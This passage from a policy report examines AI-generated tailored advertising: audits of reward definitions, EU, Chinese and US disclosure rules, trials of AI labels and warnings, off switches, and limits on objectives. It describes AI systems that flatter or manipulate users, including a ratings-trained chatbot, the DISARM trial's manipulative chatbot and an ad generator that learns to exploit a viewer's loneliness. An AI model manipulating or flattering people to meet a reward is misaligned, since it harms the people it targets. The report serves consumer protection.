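DISARM depends on a plan that lists the tactics. The phone company's system has no such plan, because it found the lonely woman by trial and error. A chatbot that learned from users' ratings might likewise flatter them without ever describing flattery as a tactic. Protecting people from these systems would require a classifier that works from the content alone, and Smith and colleagues could not build a reliable one.

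### What an auditor with inside access could check

An auditor with access to the operator's systems could test a single ad for tailoring. She could rerun the generator with the same product, context and random starting point but another person's data. If the lonely woman disappeared from the video, the man's data would have been the reason she appeared in the original.

She could also read the definition of the reward and test how it works in practice. For example, she could have the reward model score pairs of ads for thousands of users, where the ads in each pair differ only in whether they appeal to loneliness. If the lonely version scored higher mainly for people who watch alone at night, the reward would favour exploiting their loneliness, whatever the marketing team intended. She would also need to know how the company chooses between models, because that choice can favour models that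 change users.

The auditor could use the experiment logs to see which versions the system tried, how people reacted and who saw each version by random assignment. She could check whether buyers later cancelled or complained, and look for harm among small groups as well as on average. If the company had left a random group of users without tailoring for several months, she could also measure how tailoring changed people's preferences by comparing what that group and the other users wanted afterwards.

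These checks could replace the auditor's guesses about the system's purpose with facts, though they would not settle which definition of manipulation to use.

She would still have to check that the company had shown her the system it actually uses. Test accounts and donated data can help. If a volunteer has a recording of an ad that does not appear in the logs, the logs are incomplete.

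## Disclosure rules and trials of labels and warnings

An auditor might find out why a lonely woman appeared in the phone company's ad, but the man who watched it depends on what the company tells him. The company could disclose:

- that AI made the video
- that a system tailored it to him
- which data the system used
- who paid for it
- which reaction the company wanted

Current disclosure laws mostly cover whether AI was used and who paid. They rarely require operators to reveal what reaction they are trying to produce, although the little evidence available suggests that knowing this may protect users most.

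### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm COBALT, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed some of the Act's other deadlines. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, says the amendments gave only one extension under Article 50, which allowed companies whose generators were on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking the output.

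The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, contains four main duties:

- Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that provide generators must mark the output in a way that software can detect.
- Businesses that use AI to recognise emotions must tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating.
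- Businesses that use AI to make deepfakes must say so. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the chatbot duty applies only to systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange. The duty would cover OpenAI's Sponsored Agents if they were offered in Europe. It probably doesn't cover the phone company's generator, although the generator responds every time the man scrolls past.

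A machine-readable mark helps the man only if his app checks for it and shows him the result, so the deepfake rule matters more to him. The Commission's definition of a deepfake covers fakes of people who could plausibly exist, as well as fakes of real people. The content must also falsely appear authentic, which depends partly on what viewers expect. The man knows that people in ads are acting, but he may assume that a real actress was filmed. The ad would therefore probably need a visible label if the woman in it were photorealistic, but not if she were a cartoon.

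The French advertising standards body ARPP (2026) notes that the deepfake rule has no exception for advertising. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the examples of deepfakes in the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) include an ad with an AI-generated celebrity influencer and a product picture that misleads people about the product's appearance. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, expects the rule to cover a significant amount of AI-generated advertising. Ordinary ad copy usually needs no visible label, because it doesn't inform the public on a matter of public interest. In Europe, a grocery ad headline that AI rewrote to fit someone's chat could therefore appear without a label.

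The Act's emotion-recognition duty has limited relevance to manipulation. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so a system that infers loneliness from watch time needs no notice. If AI glasses read a woman's pupils to judge her mood and sell her a car, she would have to be told that they were reading her emotions, but the Commission says that the notice need not state the system's purpose.

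The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a voluntary code for companies that covers machine-readable marks and visible labels, and includes an optional EU icon in three versions. The code adds no duties to those in the Act. Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Why an ad reached someone

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label every ad and name the advertiser and, if different, whoever paid for it. Users must also be able to go directly from the ad to the main criteria used to choose who sees it. A man shown a phone ad might read that he saw it because he is over 40 and lives in Lyon. That would explain why the ad reached him, but not why it showed a woman hoping someone would ring.

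Platforms must also explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use. It is unclear how this duty applies to a system that generates a new item instead of suggesting an existing one. Even if it applies, the terms describe the system as a whole and not a particular video.

EU rules on political advertising, which have applied since October 2025, go much further. A political ad must identify its sponsor and the election or issue it concerns, and state whether personal data was used to target it. A longer notice must describe the groups targeted, the categories of personal data, the "targeting goals" and any use of AI in the targeting. If the phone ad had promoted a candidate, the man could have learned much more. But these details mostly concern how the sponsor picked an audience, and a sponsor might comply without revealing that a generator had tried eight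 other versions on the man.

Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply with these rules, which they said were unworkable. The rules also limit targeting and require separate consent for it, so the withdrawal does not show that the disclosure requirements alone were unworkable. Because of the withdrawal, there is very little evidence of how users of the largest platforms would respond to the notices.

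### China and American states

China's labelling measures have applied since September 2025 and cover text, images, audio and video. Services must put hidden labels in the file's metadata and, in many situations, must also add labels that people can see or hear. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden labels and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated.

An earlier set of Chinese rules, in force since March 2022, comes closer to addressing what an operator wants. The rules cover algorithms that generate or recommend content, and they require operators to publish the basic principles, purpose and main workings of those algorithms. However, a platform could meet this requirement with a general statement about serving users' interests, and it doesn't have to disclose the reaction each item is meant to produce.

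American states have passed narrower laws. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", AI-generated people who look like human performers but do not resemble any identifiable one. The woman in the phone ad fits this definition almost exactly. Fines are $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, so a large advertiser might risk less by ignoring this law than by ignoring Article 50.

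New York also requires companion chatbots to tell users that they are not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during longer ones. California has a similar law. Since 2019, the state has also banned companies from using bots that pose as people to deceive someone into buying something or voting a certain way.

Another New York law requires shops that use a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Advertisers could display a similar sentence when software has made an ad using the viewer's personal data, but none of the laws described here requires this for commercial ads.

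| What an operator could disclose | Rules that cover it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| AI made the content | AI Act, China's labelling measures, New York's law on synthetic performers | In the EU, visible labels on ordinary ad copy and on images that nobody would mistake for real ones |
| The content was tailored | EU political advertising rules, in part | Commercial ads and videos altered for one viewer |
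| Data used | Digital Services Act, data-protection law, political advertising rules | A list beside the ad of the viewer's own past reactions |
| Who paid | Digital Services Act, political advertising rules, consumer law | Some undeclared sponsorship, which is illegal but hard to find |
| Target reaction | China's rules on algorithms, in general terms | The reaction that a particular ad aims to produce |

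### Labels that say AI wrote a message

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans were shown AI-written messages about policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert had, and others saw no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it.

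The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels did not significantly change this. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it, even though people noticed and accepted the labels.

The label may still have had a small effect. Suppose changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points. With about 530 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 2.4 points either way. The trial could then have failed to detect the label's effect even if the label removed a fifth of the message's effect.

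Labels had a larger effect in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, an AI label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. But the AI label reduced belief in headlines whether they were true or false, and whether people or AI had written them. Many people assumed that AI had written the whole article without human supervision.

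The two studies' results may differ because a headline gives readers little to judge except its source, whereas a policy message contains reasons. The AI label on the phone ad might therefore make the man slightly less likely to believe the ad's claims about coverage. It is less clear why the label would stop a lonely voice from holding his attention.

### Warnings that a message is tailored

Carrella and colleagues found that a pop-up warning did not remove the advantage of political ads tailored to personality. The warning alerted people to tailoring they might otherwise have missed, but it did not show them which part of the message to discount. If a message has been tailored to an anxious person by adding a threat, she may find the threat just as frightening after reading the warning.

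In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021), Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tried to help people recognise targeted ads for themselves. In two online experiments with 828 people, some participants filled in a short questionnaire about their own extraversion, then judged which ads targeted people like them. The questionnaire raised their accuracy by up to 26 percentage points. It helped even without feedback on their answers, but just reading a description of extraversion did not help.

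This very short exercise had a large effect on noticing, but the experiments did not test whether people who recognised an ad were less persuaded by it. The findings of Carrella and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they would be. The training also prepared people for only one known trait. A generator that learns by trial and error may find an appeal that matches no trait measured by a questionnaire, so nobody would know what to train people to look for.

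### Warnings about a fake video and a manipulative chatbot

Video can affect judgement even when people know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to wrongdoing. A warning reduced the videos' influence, but some people who believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt. This is clearer evidence than the study of policy messages that disclosure can fail to protect people, because viewers should disregard a confession they know is fake. Someone who ignores an AI label on an argument may be judging it correctly, since an argument can be sound even if AI wrote it.

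In the DISARM trial, showing people a manipulative chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives greatly reduced its influence on their beliefs. Smith and colleagues also measured several other outcomes, which moved by different amounts:

| Outcome | Without DISARM | With DISARM | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's intentions (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 | 0.84 |
| Perceived bias of its advice (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 | 0.67 |
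| Shift in belief (points out of 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 | 0.50 |
| Rise in confidence in their own rating (points out of 100) | 11.2 | 10.7 | 0.02 |

People's intention to follow the advice fell by 0.52 standard deviations. The disclosures therefore reduced trust in the chatbot more than they changed people's beliefs or intentions. If the shifts in belief followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.5 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen person with DISARM would have moved less towards the harmful goal than a randomly chosen person without it about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the disclosures had no effect.

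Distrust of the trial's chatbot was justified, but people might also become suspicious of honest ones. After the researchers told everyone at the end what the chatbot had been trying to do, trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM.

The design of a disclosure matters as well as its content. In an early version of Smith and colleagues' disclosure, a panel beside the chat listed every tactic the chatbot had used. Most of the twelve people who tried it ignored the panel because the amount of information was overwhelming. They preferred short tags attached to the replies, so the researchers dropped the panel and kept the tags.

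DISARM protected people much better than the AI labels tested by Gallegos and colleagues, perhaps because it described what the chatbot was trying to do. The messages, risks and length of the warnings also differed, so a direct comparison is needed. Researchers could show everyone the same tailored ad and randomly vary the disclosure: that AI made the ad, that it was tailored, which data the system used, or that the system had kept changing it to hold the viewer's attention. Most of the trials described here measured only opinions or intentions, so researchers could then measure what people bought.

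### Informing without protecting

Even an accurate label that the viewer understands may not change the part of the ad that affects him. For example, a lonely man watching an ad with an AI-generated woman hears her voice before he reads the label, and knowing that software made her does not make him less lonely. If the ad is tailored to increase watch time, the company has already gained several seconds of it by the time he has read the label.

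Labels may also become less informative as they spread. If nearly every ad carries the EU's icon, it can't help people tell manipulative ads from honest ones. Smith and colleagues cite research in which disclosure backfired, for instance because people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A client whose adviser discloses a commission may worry that refusing the advice will look like an accusation.

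A system rewarded for watch time would select whichever label reduces viewing least, as it would with consent requests, so regulators would have to specify the label's size, colour and wording.

Disclosure has purposes besides making people harder to persuade. Some people want to avoid AI-generated ads whether or not the ads work on them. A machine-readable mark could let their phones hide such ads, so they wouldn't have to read labels. Gallegos and colleagues found that labels did not reduce persuasion, but concluded that they would probably increase transparency.

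Disclosure also helps people who investigate companies. Suppose the phone company had to declare that its generator was designed to maximise seconds watched. A journalist could compare that aim with those of other advertisers, and a regulator could check it against the reward in the company's code. If the company had instead declared that the generator was designed to inform customers about prices, the regulator could penalise it for a false statement. Proving the statement false would be much easier than proving that the ad manipulated the man, because the regulator would not have to define manipulation or establish what he would otherwise have done.

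These are good reasons to require companies to disclose that content is tailored and what reaction it is meant to produce, even if few users ever read the disclosure. But they don't justify treating disclosure as a defence, because a company that tells a user "we made this ad to exploit your loneliness" still intends to exploit him.

### Off switches

People can use an off switch without analysing each message. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would add controls over features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily app use and certain AI interactions. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) also reports the proposed off switch. Neither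 the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, has yet taken a position, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered making companies turn attention-maximising features off by default, but decided against it partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears another round of inconvenient settings like those for cookies. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in, though this group is not a sample of the public.

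Whether the feature is on by default could matter more than whether users can turn it off. If only one user in twenty ever changes a setting, an off switch protects 5% of users, whereas turning the feature off by default protects 95%. But some users would miss features they like and not know how to get them back. Requiring users to choose when they first open the app would avoid relying on either default.

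In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of turning off a ranking system on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. They moved randomly chosen volunteers to feeds that showed the newest posts first for three months. The study included more than 20,000 people on each app. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. A warning label might be expected to have the opposite effect, making people more critical of what they see without changing their behaviour. The researchers imposed the change, so the result doesn't show how many people would choose it, and they studied ranked posts rather than generated ones.

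The proposed off switch might not apply to the phone ad. The man could turn off autoplay and still see an ad that a generator had tailored to him. To protect him, a switch would have to stop the operator from using his reactions to make content as well as to choose it.

### Limits on permitted objectives

A regulator could instead forbid operators from rewarding models for eliciting certain reactions, so that protection would not depend on what users read or switch off. El-Sayed and colleagues argue for a precautionary approach because humans do not review most AI conversations. Limits on rewards would fit that approach, since they would apply before a system writes millions of unreviewed messages.

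China's rules on algorithms forbid operators from using models that induce addiction or excessive spending in breach of law or ethics. The EU's ban on harmful manipulation applies only if significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely. A narrower rule might forbid advertisers from rewarding a generator when viewers show signs of distress, or from using an inference that someone is lonely. An auditor could check the reward definition and the model's inputs without measuring harm to each viewer.

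Such a rule would be easy to avoid if it covered only the stated objective. The phone company could reward sales instead of seconds watched, and the generator might still produce ads that appeal to loneliness because they sell phone plans. Removing "loneliness" from the inputs would not prevent this, because late-night viewing can reveal much the same thing. The auditor would have to test what the system produces for different people.

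The proposed Digital Fairness Act leaves out a ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included this ban. The Act's article on personalised ads bans only the use of sensitive data, such as data about health, and the profiling of minors.

Other parts of the proposal might still help the man. One would forbid businesses from operating online interfaces in ways likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers", but lawyers could argue about whether an ad's content is part of an interface. Another would treat someone as vulnerable if a misfortune or circumstance was serious enough to impair their judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that vulnerability depends on the situation and can come from loneliness or exhaustion. An ordinary lonely evening may not meet the proposed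 test, even if the ad system has learned to exploit it.

### Bans for children

The case for measures that don't rely on disclosure is strongest for children, because a label helps only people who can understand it and act on it. The Digital Fairness Act would extend the EU ban on showing minors ads based on profiling from online platforms to other businesses. The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which deals with age checks. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

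The proposed ad ban would apply only when a business knows with reasonable certainty that the viewer is a minor, and it would not require the business to collect more data to find out. Businesses would therefore not have to check every visitor's age, but they would also have little reason to find out which visitors are minors.

A ban on profiling also does not stop companies from optimising ads for a whole group. A toy company could train a generator on the average clicks of thousands of children and show the resulting ads to everyone who opens a children's game, without holding any data about the child who sees them. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to restrict what the company may train the generator to maximise, or ban the ads from children's games.
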